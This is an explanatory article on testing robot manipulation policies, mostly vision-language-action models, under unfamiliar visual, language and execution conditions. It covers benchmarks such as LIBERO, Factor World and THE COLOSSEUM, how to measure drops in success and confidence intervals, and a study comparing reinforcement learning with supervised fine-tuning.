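# Testing robot policies under unfamiliar visual and semantic conditions: evaluation design and its pitfalls

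## What it means to test a robot policy outside its training conditions

A robot policy is a learned program that maps what a robot senses, and usually a written instruction, to the robot's next actions. Many manipulation policies learn by imitation. A person steers the arm through a task dozens of times, and training adjusts the program until its actions match the person's. Such a policy may put a carrot on a plate nearly every time in the scene where the person demonstrated it, then fail when someone moves the camera. Several benchmarks now vary conditions such as camera position. To compare their results, a reader needs to know what counts as a task or a change to it, and how certain the success rates are.

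The carrot task comes from *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025). It uses a physical arm in a replica of a kitchen-sink scene from Bridge V2, a public dataset of robot demonstrations. The instruction is "put carrot on plate". At each time step, the policy receives a camera image and the instruction and outputs a small movement. The arm carries it out, and the cycle repeats with a new image. One attempt is called a rollout, episode or trial. Gao and colleagues end a rollout after 100 steps, or sooner if the robot succeeds or gets into a dangerous or unrecoverable state. A person judges the rollout successful if the carrot rests stably on the plate, the gripper has let go, and the plate has not tipped over. The success rate is the share of rollouts that succeed.

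In simulation, a program judges success, and its rule can be more lenient. On LIBERO, a benchmark described below, a rollout succeeds if the success condition is met at least once before the time limit (*eRLT*, 2026). Under such a rule, a carrot that lands on the plate counts even if it would have rolled off a second later.

Most of the policies in the following cases are vision-language-action models (VLAs). *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues, 2025) defines a VLA as a system that needs both images and a natural-language instruction as input and directly generates control commands. This definition excludes systems in which a language model only chooses among ready-made skills. From here on, the term refers only to policies built on a pretrained vision-language model, which is a network that has already learned from large amounts of images and text.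 Kawaharazuka and colleagues trace this design to RT-2, the second of Google's Robotics Transformer models, and say it has been the standard since. The hope is that knowledge from the internet will carry over to objects and phrasings that appeared in no robot demonstration, and much of the testing outside the training conditions checks whether it does.

### What a perturbation changes

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, give a compact notation for a task:

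T = (l, e, G), with e = (W, O, R₀)

Here l is the instruction and e the environment. G is the success test, which returns 1 if a state of the world satisfies the instruction and 0 otherwise. The environment has a visual context W, a set of objects O, and their initial layout R₀. A policy's performance on T is the probability that G returns 1 at some step before the time limit.

For the carrot task, l is "put carrot on plate", W is the sink and the light on it, O includes the carrot and the plate, R₀ is where they lie, and G is the rule that the carrot must rest on the plate. Each kind of perturbation replaces one part. A new background replaces W, a recoloured or resized object replaces O, a moved object replaces R₀, and a paraphrase replaces l. For a change of task, Zhou and colleagues replace only G in their formula. This is incomplete, because the policy receives the goal only through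 the instruction, so l must change too. A moved camera fits awkwardly because it changes only the view of the scene. It is simplest to count it as a change to W.

The notation locates a change in the task. Gao and colleagues sort changes by their effect on the policy's inputs and on the actions it has to produce, and they use three definitions:

- A perturbation is visual if the distribution of initial images changes.
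- It is semantic if the language instruction changes.
- It is behavioural if an expert policy, one that reliably succeeds at the task, would have to change its actions.

From here on the name for a behavioural change is execution perturbation.

One change can meet several of these definitions. If a ball replaces the carrot and the instruction becomes "put ball on plate", the image and the words change, and the gripper has to close differently. Purely behavioural changes are unusual because both the image and the words must stay the same. Gao and colleagues give the example of changes to hidden properties, such as an object's mass or friction. The table applies both schemes to conditions from their experiments.

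| Change to the carrot task | Part of T | Visual | Semantic | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sink turns red | W | yes | | |
| "put the orange object on the plate" | l | | yes | |
| The carrot starts farther from the robot | R₀ | yes | | yes |
| A small real carrot replaces the usual one | O | yes | | yes |
| "put carrot in sink" | l, G | | yes | yes |
| A ball replaces the carrot, "put ball on plate" | l, O, G | yes | yes | yes |

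The two schemes classify object size differently. Zhou and colleagues group it with colour and texture as an attribute of the object. Gao and colleagues treat a smaller carrot as a different sort of problem from a purple one, because the robot has to grasp it differently. Their distinction seems more useful when a policy fails, since a policy can recognise the small carrot and still close its gripper in the wrong place.

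Within these categories, Gao and colleagues define 22 finer axes, such as viewpoint, rephrasing and object pose. They tested 55 perturbations of four base tasks, covering 13 of the axes, in 885 rollouts with VLAs. Policies handled purely visual changes better than execution changes, except when the camera moved. They were mostly weak on semantic changes, despite their language-model backbones. Across policies, the average correlation between performance on different axes in the same category was 0.84 for visual axes but −0.07 for semantic axes. How well a policy handled a rephrased instruction therefore did not predict how well it handled an instruction that mentioned "the orange object". These correlations are based on only a handful of policies, but they are a reason to distrust any single score for "semantic generalisation".

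### How far the test lies from the training data

Suppose the demonstrations put the carrot at various spots within a small square on the counter. A test with the carrot at new spots inside that square is still in-distribution, because those spots come from the training range. Painting the sink a colour that appears in no demonstration makes the test out-of-distribution (OOD) in one factor and leaves the others unchanged. "Put carrot in sink" goes further because it is a new task, with its own instruction and success test, even though nothing in the scene has moved.

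The meaning of a low score depends on whether the test conditions fall within the training range. If success falls on new samples from that range, either the policy or its developers' successive choices have probably become fitted to particular starting positions. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested for this on two simulated benchmarks in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* and got opposite results. When they redrew LIBERO's starting states with the benchmark's own generator, success changed by less than one percentage point for each of three policies. CALVIN's official test always places its blocks at the same poses, although training varied them. Placing the blocks elsewhere in the training range lowered the score of every policy they tried. A fall under perturbation therefore doesn't always show a failure to generalise beyond the training conditions, and a test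 that samples narrowly can overstate even in-distribution success.

If a policy's success rate falls when the sink is a colour absent from training, the fall measures poor generalisation over colour, provided that nothing else changed. Keeping everything else fixed takes work on a physical robot, so Gao and colleagues periodically compared the live camera image with the demonstrations and readjusted the scene when the two had drifted apart. The cause of a failure is harder to identify on a new task. The policy may have misread the instruction, picked out the wrong object or been unable to perform the motion, and the success rate alone doesn't distinguish between these causes.

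VLAs pose a further difficulty because hardly anyone can list everything in their pretraining data. Gao and colleagues dealt with this by recording ten demonstrations of the carrot task in the test scene and defining every perturbation relative to them. They trained each policy on these demonstrations together with its original robot data. Their red sink is therefore new relative to the ten demonstrations, but the larger dataset may contain another red sink.

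LIBERO is at the near end of this scale. Liu, Zhu and colleagues built it (*LIBERO*, 2023) to study lifelong learning, in which a robot learns tasks one after another and should still be able to do the earlier ones. *OpenVLA* (2024), which introduced a widely used open-source VLA, instead fine-tuned a policy on demonstrations of a group of tasks and tested it on the same tasks, and later papers on VLAs have adopted this protocol. They commonly report four groups, or suites, of ten tasks each. In LIBERO-Spatial, the robot always puts a bowl on a plate and has to choose between two identical bowls by their location. LIBERO-Object has a different object to pick up in each task, LIBERO-Goal keeps the objects and their layout but changes the goal, and LIBERO-Long contains longer tasks. Each task comes with 50 demonstrations that people recorded by remote control. A scene file limits how much the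 starting scene can vary. In the file for "open the top drawer of the cabinet and put the bowl in it", the bowl starts within 0.025 units of a fixed point along each axis of the table, and success means that the drawer is open and the bowl is in it. Test scenes differ from training scenes only by small shifts of this kind. In the notation above, as Zhou and colleagues point out, l, W, O and G stay the same and only R₀ changes slightly. Leading policies now succeed in nearly every rollout on these suites.

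### Measuring the drop

Write p_ID for the success rate in-distribution and p_OOD for the rate under a perturbation. Then

absolute drop = p_ID − p_OOD

relative drop = (p_ID − p_OOD) / p_ID

The absolute drop is the fall in success rate in percentage points, and the relative drop is that fall as a share of the original success rate. Gao and colleagues' counts for the carrot task show how the two can differ. After training on the ten demonstrations, the policies tested were OpenVLA, a smaller relative called MiniVLA, and a third-party reimplementation of π0, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence.

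| Policy | Unchanged | Red sink | New camera position | Ball for carrot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 3/5 | 1/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
| MiniVLA | 5/5 | 3/5 | 1/5 | 3/5 |
| π0 (reimplementation) | 4/5 | 5/5 | 0/5 | 1/5 |

With the red sink, OpenVLA's success rate falls from 60% to 20% and MiniVLA's from 100% to 60%. Both lose 40 points, but the relative drop is 67% for OpenVLA and 40% for MiniVLA. Either measure can be misleading by itself. The absolute drop can make weak policies look more robust than they are, because a policy cannot lose more points than it started with. When the camera moves, for example, OpenVLA loses 60 points and π0 loses 80, yet both end at zero. The relative drop avoids this problem, but it varies widely when p_ID is small and is undefined when p_ID is zero. A report of either drop should therefore include both success rates.

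π0 did better with the red sink than without it, a drop of −20 points. Nobody should conclude that red sinks help. With five rollouts per condition, 20 points is one carrot.

### How sure a success rate is

The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval. If p is the observed success rate in n rollouts, the simplest version is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The formula assumes that the rollouts are independent and share one underlying chance of success. If the test were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals should contain that chance. The interval is widest at p = 0.5, where the formula gives the following.

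| Rollouts | Margin | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ± 31 points | 19% to 81% |
| 50 | ± 14 points | 36% to 64% |
| 500 | ± 4.4 points | 45.6% to 54.4% |

All three sample sizes are common in practice. *HAF-VLA* (2026) runs ten rollouts per method and task on a physical humanoid robot. LIBERO evaluations usually run 50 rollouts per task, or 500 per suite, as *Geometric Action Model for Robot Policy Learning* (2026) does. The interval narrows with the square root of the number of rollouts, so fifty times as many rollouts make it only about seven times narrower. A drop in success rate is even less certain because both rates are estimates. With 50 independent rollouts in each condition and rates near one half, the margin of error on the drop is about 20 percentage points.

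The interval reflects only chance variation between rollouts. It does not include variation from retraining the policy with a different random seed, and it cannot correct for unrepresentative starting positions in the test.

The simple formula is unreliable when the success rate is near 0 or 1. It estimates the spread from the observed p, and p(1 − p) is zero when p is 0 or 1, so ten successes in ten rollouts give an interval from 100% to 100%. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), on the evaluation of software agents, warns of such zero-width intervals and of poor coverage at extreme rates in general, which means that the interval misses the true rate more often than the intended 5% of the time. The formula can also give impossible limits, such as an upper limit of 109% for nine successes in ten. *VoLo* (2026), a paper on robot manipulation, cites a rule of thumb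 that the formula is acceptable when n × p(1 − p) is at least 5. That requires 106 rollouts at a 95% success rate and 506 at 99%.

Both papers use the Wilson interval instead. It starts from the other side: for each possible true rate, it checks whether the observed count would be surprising, and keeps the rates for which it would not. With z = 1.96 the limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

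The 95% Wilson interval for a policy's success rate is 72% to 100% if it succeeds in all 10 of 10 rollouts, and 93% to 100% if it succeeds in all 50 of 50. A policy that succeeds in 495 of the 500 rollouts of a LIBERO suite has an interval of 97.7% to 99.6%, which would include a competing policy's score of 98%.

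## Factor World and the Colosseum benchmarks: changing one condition at a time

The red-sink test changed one property of the scene and kept the rest fixed. One-factor testing does this systematically. The designer lists the properties that can vary, called factors, and chooses some values of each for training and others for testing. Each held-out environment then gives one factor a test value and keeps the others at their training values.

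### Factor World

Xie, Lee and colleagues (2023) used this design in simulation and on a physical robot in *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation*. Their simulated benchmark, Factor World, has 19 tasks and 11 factors: lighting; distractors (objects irrelevant to the task); the textures of the table, background and object; the object's size, shape and starting position; the positions of the table and camera; and the arm's starting pose.

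The experiments covered seven of these factors on three tasks: moving a block to a goal, moving a block from one bin to another, and opening a door. Xie and colleagues left out object size and shape because it is hard to write a demonstration program that can handle any object. They left out the arm's starting pose because an operator can usually fix it. The object's starting position varied in every episode. The remaining factors had these values:

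| Factor | Training values | Test values |
|---|---|---|
| Textures of table, background and object | 81 images, plus plain colours | 81 other images, plus plain colours |
| Distractors | 100 object models | 70 other models |
| Lighting | brightness settings from 0.2 to 0.8 | new settings in the same range |
| Camera and table position | within 2.5 cm of the default along each axis | new positions in the same range |

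"Held-out" therefore means different things for different factors. The test images and distractors never appear in training, whereas the test camera positions come from the training range and are, strictly speaking, in-distribution. But training uses only five cameras, so much of that range may be some distance from any camera position in the demonstrations.

Each training environment has one sampled value for every factor, such as table texture or camera position. For each task, Xie and colleagues collected 1,000 or 2,000 demonstrations, spread over 5, 20, 50 or 100 training environments. They trained a policy on the demonstrations, then resampled one factor to make 100 test environments. The gap for that factor is the absolute drop in success rate from the training environments to the test environments, averaged over the three tasks and five training runs per task.

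The gap between success in training and test environments was smaller for new backgrounds, distractors and lighting than for new table textures, table positions, object textures and camera positions. The largest gap was about 40 percentage points with five training environments, and every gap was below 10 with 100. Success in the test environments rose as the variety grew, but some policies also did slightly worse in their training environments, which narrowed the gap without making them more robust.

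The physical robot had to pick up a named object, such as a Pepsi can, from a counter with other objects on it. Its policy used the architecture of RT-1, the predecessor of RT-2, and was trained on more than 115,000 demonstrations. Xie and colleagues tested two or three new values of each factor. Their reported percentages are consistent with 12 trials per value, which would mean 24 or 36 per factor.

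| Condition | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 91.7% |
| New background | 88.9% |
| New lighting | 83.3% |
| New distractors | 80.6% |
| New table texture | 52.8% |
| New camera angle | 45.8% |

Xie and colleagues conclude that the order of difficulty is consistent between simulation and the physical robot. The data support an easier group (background, lighting and distractors) and a harder group (table texture and camera), but not an order within either group. Camera and table texture are 7 points apart on the physical robot, and with so few trials the margin of error on that difference is about 26 points. Backgrounds were the easiest change on the physical robot but harder than lighting or distractors in simulation.

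Xie and colleagues suggest that backgrounds were easy for the physical robot because its training data contained many of them. In another experiment, they trained a policy on only the 35% of demonstrations that came from the test setting, leaving out those that showed other jobs, such as opening a fridge. It did about as well on the unchanged tasks as the policy trained on all the demonstrations, but much worse under most of the changes. A factor's place in the ranking therefore depends partly on the training data.

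### THE COLOSSEUM

*THE COLOSSEUM* (Pumacay, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) scaled the design up to 20 tasks and 14 factors. The tasks come from RLBench, an existing simulated benchmark, and range from opening a drawer to emptying a dishwasher. Six factors are the colour, texture and size of the object that the robot handles, such as a wine bottle, and the same three properties of the object that receives it, such as a rack. Another six are the colour and texture of the table, the texture of the background, the light, the distractors and the camera's pose. The last two, friction and mass, are hard to see in an image. Not every factor applies to every task. Opening a drawer, for example, involves no receiving object.

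Policies train on 100 unperturbed demonstrations per task. Each test set contains 25 episodes of one task under one condition. Pumacay and colleagues ran five policies, none of them a VLA. R3M-MLP and MVP-MLP pass camera images through a fixed, pretrained vision network and train only a small network on top. PerAct and RVT also use depth measurements. PerAct turns the scene into a grid of small cubes, and RVT redraws the scene from new viewpoints. VoxPoser is not trained on the tasks and uses a language model to write code that guides the arm.

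The Colosseum's main result is a relative drop in success of 30–50% across the factors, and of at least 75% when all of them changed at once. These drops are not very informative for two of the policies, R3M-MLP and MVP-MLP. Both averaged about 3% success over all 20 tasks and never succeeded on 15 of them even without a perturbation, so the relative drop on those 15 is undefined. Pumacay and colleagues observe that MVP-MLP coped well with distractors and suggest that pretraining on cluttered real scenes helped. Its average success rose from 3.4% to 3.8% with distractors, but this average combines a rise from 8% to 40% on closing a laptop with a fall from 40% to 8% on closing a box.

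PerAct and RVT succeeded often enough for a comparison. These averages come from the per-task results that Pumacay and colleagues publish, for the seven factors that apply to all 20 tasks:

| Condition | PerAct | RVT |
|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed | 34% | 44% |
| Colour of the handled object | 24% | 26% |
| Table colour | 30% | 30% |
| Table texture | 23% | 45% |
| Light | 29% | 34% |
| Distractors | 27% | 19% |
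| Background texture | 34% | 46% |
| Camera pose | 36% | 42% |

Distractors were among the easier changes in the 2023 results, but they are the most harmful for RVT. A new table texture hurts PerAct more than any other factor in the results table and does RVT no harm. Moving the camera barely affects either policy. Pumacay and colleagues say this is because both policies convert the camera images into a three-dimensional model of the scene or into new views, so they don't depend directly on where the camera stands. R3M-MLP and MVP-MLP do depend directly on camera position, and the paper lists camera pose among the factors that hurt them most. A policy's architecture, like its training data, can therefore determine whether a factor is among the least or most harmful.

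Each drop in success also depends on the unperturbed success rate. PerAct opened the drawer in 28% of unperturbed episodes, but in 80% after the table changed colour and 76% after the camera moved. With 25 episodes per condition, these differences are too large to plausibly be due to chance, and there is no obvious reason why a recoloured table would make a drawer easier to open. The unperturbed test set may have been unusually hard, which would distort the drop for every factor on that task. Pumacay and colleagues trained and tested each policy with a single random seed, so their results include no repeat measurement to check this.

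The Colosseum compares simulation with reality using four tasks rebuilt with 3D-printed objects and one PerAct policy trained in each setting. It reports an average R² of 0.614 between simulated and physical success rates, where R² is the share of variation in one set of results that a straight-line fit to the other accounts for. But each point in this analysis is one run of one task. If inserting a peg is hard in both settings and sliding a block is easy in both, R² can be high even when the perturbations have different effects in simulation and reality. The direct evidence on factors is more modest. For five of them, including light and distractors, the average gap between simulated and physical success stayed under 5 points.

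They also tested whether combinations of perturbations resemble real scenes, such as a workbench or a dining table. For two of three combinations they report strong correlations, with R² values of 0.75 and 0.83. But R² doesn't show whether a correlation is positive or negative, and the run-by-run success rates they publish give correlations of about −0.87 and −0.91, so success tended to be higher in one setting when it was lower in the other. A correlation of either sign means little here, because the runs in one scene weren't paired with the runs in the other. The average success rates are more encouraging, because they rank the three combinations in the same order as the matching real scenes, although success was lower in the real scenes. The robot succeeded in 64%, 36% and 24% of episodes with the combinations, and in 46%, 20% and 12% in the real scenes.

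### When several factors change together

One-factor results would be easier to use if they predicted what happens when several factors change together. Xie and colleagues tested all 21 pairs of their seven simulated factors and compared each pair with the harder of its two members:

(P_A+B − min(P_A, P_B)) / min(P_A, P_B)

P_A and P_B are the success rates when factor A or factor B changes alone, and P_A+B is the rate when both change. For 16 pairs, the result was within 6% of zero. The Factor World paper concluded that most pairs don't compound, so researchers can study factors separately. On the physical robot, success was 52.8% with a new table texture and 50.0% when the distractors were new too.

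Another natural baseline assumes that each change independently removes a share of the successes, so the remaining shares multiply. For the physical robot, this predicts a success rate of 0.528 × 0.806 / 0.917, or 46%, with a new texture and new distractors. The observed rate was 50%, but it comes from about 36 trials, too few to distinguish between the two baselines. In simulation, training on 100 environments left gaps under 10 points, and with gaps that small, both baselines give similar predictions for a pair of changes.

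The rules give different predictions when many factors change. If only the hardest change mattered, PerAct should succeed about 23% of the time when everything in THE COLOSSEUM changes, as it does with a new table texture alone. Instead, PerAct and RVT each succeeded in 6% or 7% of episodes. Multiplying the retained shares for the seven factors in the table above predicts roughly 10% for PerAct and 6% for RVT, even without the other factors. The calculation is rough because it multiplies averages taken over different tasks, but it suggests that moderate separate effects can together cause a collapse when all factors change at once, without any special interaction between them. Later experiments on LIBERO measured such interactions directly.

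Pumacay and colleagues also trained PerAct on demonstrations in which all factors varied. Its success rate under the full set of perturbations rose by 21.1 points to about 27.5%, still 7 points below the unperturbed rate. They infer that part of the fall occurs because the perturbations make the tasks harder, not because they are unfamiliar. A smaller object, for example, is harder to grasp. Without this comparison, a measured drop combines the effects of added difficulty and failure to generalise.

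### Colosseum V2: instructions and motion

The 2024 benchmark did not vary the wording of instructions as a separate factor. *COLOSSEUM V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026) added this, along with a faster simulator and tasks for two arms. It has 28 tasks and 19 perturbations. Eleven perturbations are visual, four concern the instruction, and three, called action perturbations, change the size of either object or randomise the starting poses. The last combines all the others, except that it can include only one of the four instruction perturbations because they are mutually exclusive. Each combination of task and perturbation gets 200 episodes instead of 25, which cuts the margin of error near a 50% success rate from about 20 percentage points to about 7.

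The four language conditions differ in how a policy that listens to its instructions should react:

- A paraphrase keeps the meaning, as when "raise the cube to the target height" becomes "lift the cube up to the specified height". Success should stay the same.
- An instruction from another task asks for something else. A policy that follows it should stop doing the original task.
- Random English words give the policy nothing to follow.
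- With no instruction at all, a policy can only infer the task from the scene.

A drop therefore counts against the policy in the first condition but in its favour in the second, so averaging the two would combine a failure with correct behaviour.

Morgan and colleagues compared the policies π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, and ACT, a much smaller model. ACT is not pretrained on robot data, but it uses a frozen language encoder from CLIP, a pretrained vision-language model. In the table, unperturbed success is the average over all tasks, and the other rows give the average fall in success, in per cent.

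| | ACT, one arm | ACT, two arms | π0.5, one arm | π0.5, two arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed success | 29% | 45% | 21% | 13% |
| Fall, visual | 28.6 | 29.1 | 7.7 | 9.9 |
| Fall, language | 0.3 | −0.6 | 19.2 | 24.0 |
| Fall, action | 11.2 | 18.2 | 10.1 | 4.1 |
| Fall, starting pose only | 21.8 | 40.9 | 12.9 | 51.4 |

Morgan and colleagues describe the figures for action as relative decreases but are less clear about whether the others are too. Their averages include only tasks with at least 10% unperturbed success. This avoids the worst distortions from near-zero baselines, but it also means the averages for ACT and π0.5 may cover different tasks.

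ACT succeeds more often than the VLA in familiar scenes, but its success rate falls more when the visual conditions change. Morgan and colleagues attribute the VLA's visual robustness to its pretraining and its larger vision encoder, which has about 400 million parameters compared with ACT's 11 million. The experiment can't isolate the effect of either because the two policies also differ in architecture and training settings. It does show that the policy that performs better in-distribution is not necessarily more robust.

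There are at least two possible explanations for why ACT's performance barely fell when the language changed. Morgan and colleagues suggest that its fixed language encoder still maps paraphrases to similar internal representations, whereas fine-tuning may have fitted π0.5's encoder to the exact training sentences. A simpler explanation is that ACT hardly uses the instruction, because the objects on the table already reveal the task. Other benchmarks have found VLAs that ignore their instructions. The condition without an instruction can separate the two explanations, because only a policy that relies on the instruction should fail there. If the published average includes that condition, ACT's fall of 0.3% favours the simpler explanation.

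The action average for π0.5 with two arms hides a similar problem, because changes that make the task easier can cancel out a serious weakness. Random starting poses cut success by 51.4%, but the average drop over the three action perturbations is only 4.1%, so the two size changes must have raised success by an average of about 20%. Morgan and colleagues note that enlarging an object often helps, as with a banana that is easier to scoop when it is bigger.

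Morgan and colleagues checked their simulation results on hardware for only three single-arm tasks and one policy, ACT. Simulation predicted relative drops in success, with an average R² of 0.798, but not absolute success rates. It also closely matched the order of conditions, with an average rank correlation of 0.916. They fitted each task separately, which avoids the mixing of task difficulty in the 2024 analysis. However, each task had at most six conditions, and the hardware check included no VLA, so the language and pose results for π0.5 were not tested physically.

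### What a ranking of factors means

A one-factor test can support a claim like "with this training data, changing the table texture to one of these patterns lowers this policy's success rate by 39 points". Such a claim helps in finding a remedy. Xie and colleagues, for instance, found that randomly cropping the training images improved success with new camera angles and, unexpectedly, with new table textures.

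The claim is weaker when it compares two factors. Moving a camera by 2.5 centimetres and replacing wood with a floral pattern have no common unit, so the designer's choice of step size partly determines which looks worse. Xie and colleagues report that the gap roughly doubled when they widened the range of camera and table positions from 2.5 to 5 and then 7.5 centimetres either side of the default. Their ranking of simulated factors uses the narrowest range. With wider ranges, table position might have moved from the level of table texture to the top.

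The same problem affects averages for a single factor. THE COLOSSEUM varies the size of a basketball by 25% in either direction but the size of a hockey stick by only 5%, because larger changes would interfere with the task. Pumacay and colleagues report that object size had less effect than colour or light, but some of that difference may be due to the small size changes.

One partial remedy is to plot success against the size of the change instead of reporting one number, which works for distances and brightness but not for textures. *VLA-Arena* (2026) grades difficulty separately for task structure, language and visual input, although a given level on one axis may not be as large a step as the same level on another. In one comparison, Xie and colleagues matched the material of the change by using the same patterned papers to cover the counter and the wall behind it. Success was 52.8% with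 a new counter and 88.9% with a new wall. The match is imperfect because the two surfaces may fill different shares of the image, but this is better evidence than any comparison between a texture and a camera angle.

The most relevant scale is often how much a factor varies where the robot will work. A single-factor test does not supply this, nor does it show how often the change occurs. Expected success in use depends on both:

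expected success = sum over conditions of (share of rollouts under the condition × success rate under it)

In Xie and colleagues' tests on a physical robot, a new camera angle lowered the success rate by 45.9 points and new distractors lowered it by 11.1. If, for illustration, the camera were knocked out of place in 5% of rollouts and unfamiliar objects lay on the counter in 80%, the camera shifts would lower overall success by 2.3 points and the distractors by 8.9. The distractors would do about four times as much damage, even though they rank as much easier. An operator can also bolt the camera down, whereas the clutter on a kitchen counter will keep changing. Pumacay and colleagues justify their factors by noting that most of them vary in large datasets of real robot demonstrations. This shows that the changes happen, but an unweighted average over 14 factors still treats them as equally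 common.

The 2023 ranking of factors by difficulty has held only in part. New backgrounds remained easy for PerAct and RVT in 2024. Camera changes remained hard for policies that work directly from ordinary camera images, including those that Gao and colleagues tested on the carrot task, but policies that rebuild the scene in three dimensions were an exception. Distractors, which had a mild effect in the 2023 ranking, had a severe effect on RVT. The 2026 results average over eleven visual changes, so they cannot confirm or refute an order among them. For π0.5, the average loss from these changes is small compared with its losses on language. Its largest reported drop comes from randomised starting poses, a factor missing from the 2023 ranking because Xie and colleagues varied the object's starting position in every training and test episode.

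## A pick-and-place study comparing reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning

Morgan and colleagues' two policies differed in too many ways to show what made one more robust. In *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) instead fine-tuned the same model, OpenVLA, for one task by two methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the policy to imitate demonstrations, and reinforcement learning (RL) trains it by trial and error against a reward. They then evaluated both versions on 15 held-out tests.

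The study concludes that RL generalises much better than supervised fine-tuning when the robot has to move differently, moderately better when the objects or instructions change, and about equally well when only the appearance of the scene changes. The conclusion about appearance depends on how robustness is measured.

### One task and its held-out versions

In the ManiSkill simulator, a robot arm picks up an object and puts it on a plate. Training uses 16 tables and 16 objects, and varies the starting positions of the object and the plate. For testing, Liu and colleagues set aside 5 tables, 9 objects, 16 receptacles to replace the plate, 16 textures to lay over the image and 16 phrasings of the instruction. Neither method trains on any of these. As with the red sink in the carrot task, "unseen" means unseen during fine-tuning.

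| Category | Test | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | Unseen table | A held-out table and its surroundings |
| Visual | Dynamic texture, weak and strong | A shifting pattern covers the foreground |
| Visual | Dynamic noise, weak and strong | A shifting pattern covers the whole image |
| Semantic | Unseen object | A held-out object replaces the usual ones |
| Semantic | Unseen receptacle | A held-out receptacle replaces the plate |
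| Semantic | Unseen phrasing | For example, "pick up kitchen shovel and set it down on plate" |
| Semantic | Two seen objects | The instruction names one of two training objects |
| Semantic | Two unseen objects | The same, with held-out objects |
| Semantic | Distracting receptacle | A second receptacle stands in the scene |
| Semantic | Two unseen receptacles | For example, "put banana on sheet metal" |
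| Execution | Unseen positions | Object and receptacle start outside the training area |
| Execution | Unseen robot pose | The arm starts in a new pose |
| Execution | Object moved mid-rollout | The object changes place while the robot is working |

The training scene contains one object and one plate, so a policy could ignore the instruction and still succeed every time. The tests therefore include scenes with two objects, where the policy has to use the instruction to pick the right one. Testing first with familiar objects and then with held-out ones also helps to separate difficulty choosing the right object from difficulty with new objects.

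Each category is named for the main purpose of its tests, but an unseen object usually changes the grasp too, as the ball that replaced the carrot did. A policy can therefore fail a "semantic" test because it cannot pick up the object, such as a champagne glass.

### Two ways to fine-tune the same model

OpenVLA keeps no record of earlier images. It outputs each movement as a series of tokens. Each token stands for a rounded value of one part of the movement, such as how far the gripper should move forward. Like a language model predicting the next word, OpenVLA assigns a probability to every possible token.

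SFT raises the probability of the tokens that match a demonstration. Here the demonstrations came from a motion planner, a program that computes a path for the arm. Liu and colleagues trained policies on increasing numbers of demonstrations. The benefit levelled off at 16,000, so they used the policy trained on that many as their baseline. This was sensible because if they had compared RL with a policy trained on a few hundred demonstrations, they could have credited RL with gains that more demonstrations would also have produced.

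The study used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for RL. The policy attempts the task in many simulated scenes and collects rewards. *What to Ignore, What to React* (Peng, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which later built on the same setup, gave a reward of 1 for a successful placement, 0.1 for grasping the object and another 0.1 for holding it for a few steps. PPO also trains a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from a given situation. The advantage, written Â, measures how much better an action turned out than the critic estimated. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative one less likely.

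A large update based on a few lucky rollouts could ruin the policy, so PPO limits each step. For every action it maximises

min(w × Â, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Â)

Here w is the action's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data, and "clip" keeps w between the two limits. Peng and colleagues use ε = 0.2. If an action with a positive advantage had a probability of 0.10, raising that probability to 0.12 improves the objective, but raising it further brings no more benefit until the policy has collected new rollouts.

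Liu and colleagues also tried GRPO and DPO, two methods popular for language models. GRPO drops the critic and compares rollouts from the same starting state with one another. DPO learns from pairs of rollouts in which one is better than the other. PPO consistently beat both. Liu and colleagues suggest that GRPO became unstable because the conditions it learns from keep shifting, and that DPO was hindered by sparse rewards and a mismatch between its training data and the states the policy reached.

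Three changes made PPO training more efficient. The critic shares most of its network with the policy, which cut graphics memory use by 45% and made training 53% faster. A warm-up on demonstrations cut the simulated steps needed by about half, and making fewer passes over each batch of experience shortened the running time. Because of the warm-up, the study compares imitation alone with imitation followed by RL.

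### The success rates

The appendix to the study gives the success rates below. The drops start from each method's own in-distribution rate.

| Condition | Success, SFT | Success, RL | Absolute drop, SFT | Absolute drop, RL | Relative drop, SFT | Relative drop, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 78.1% | 93.8% | | | | |
| Unseen table | 71.9% | 84.4% | 6.2 | 9.4 | 7.9% | 10.0% |
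| Strong image noise | 50.5% | 66.7% | 27.6 | 27.1 | 35.3% | 28.9% |
| Unseen object | 45.3% | 71.4% | 32.8 | 22.4 | 42.0% | 23.9% |
| Two unseen objects | 29.7% | 57.8% | 48.4 | 36.0 | 62.0% | 38.4% |
| Unseen robot pose | 33.9% | 79.7% | 44.2 | 14.1 | 56.6% | 15.0% |

RL has the higher success rate in every row. Its lead ranges from 12.5 points on the unseen table to 45.8 points with a new robot pose.

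All twelve rates match whole numbers of successes out of 192 rollouts. If that is the sample size, the margin of error on a difference between the two methods is between 7 and 10 points, and chance variation between rollouts does not plausibly explain any of the leads. Training runs also vary, and published results from RLinf, a training framework that shares authors with the study, give a rough idea of how much. A PPO policy trained with RLinf's software beat Liu and colleagues' PPO policy by 1.6 points on the visual tests, 3.4 on the semantic tests and 3.7 on the execution tests. Those gaps are much smaller than most of RL's leads over SFT, although they come from only two runs.

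The 192 rollouts with an unseen object also share just nine objects, a small sample of the things a robot might have to pick up.

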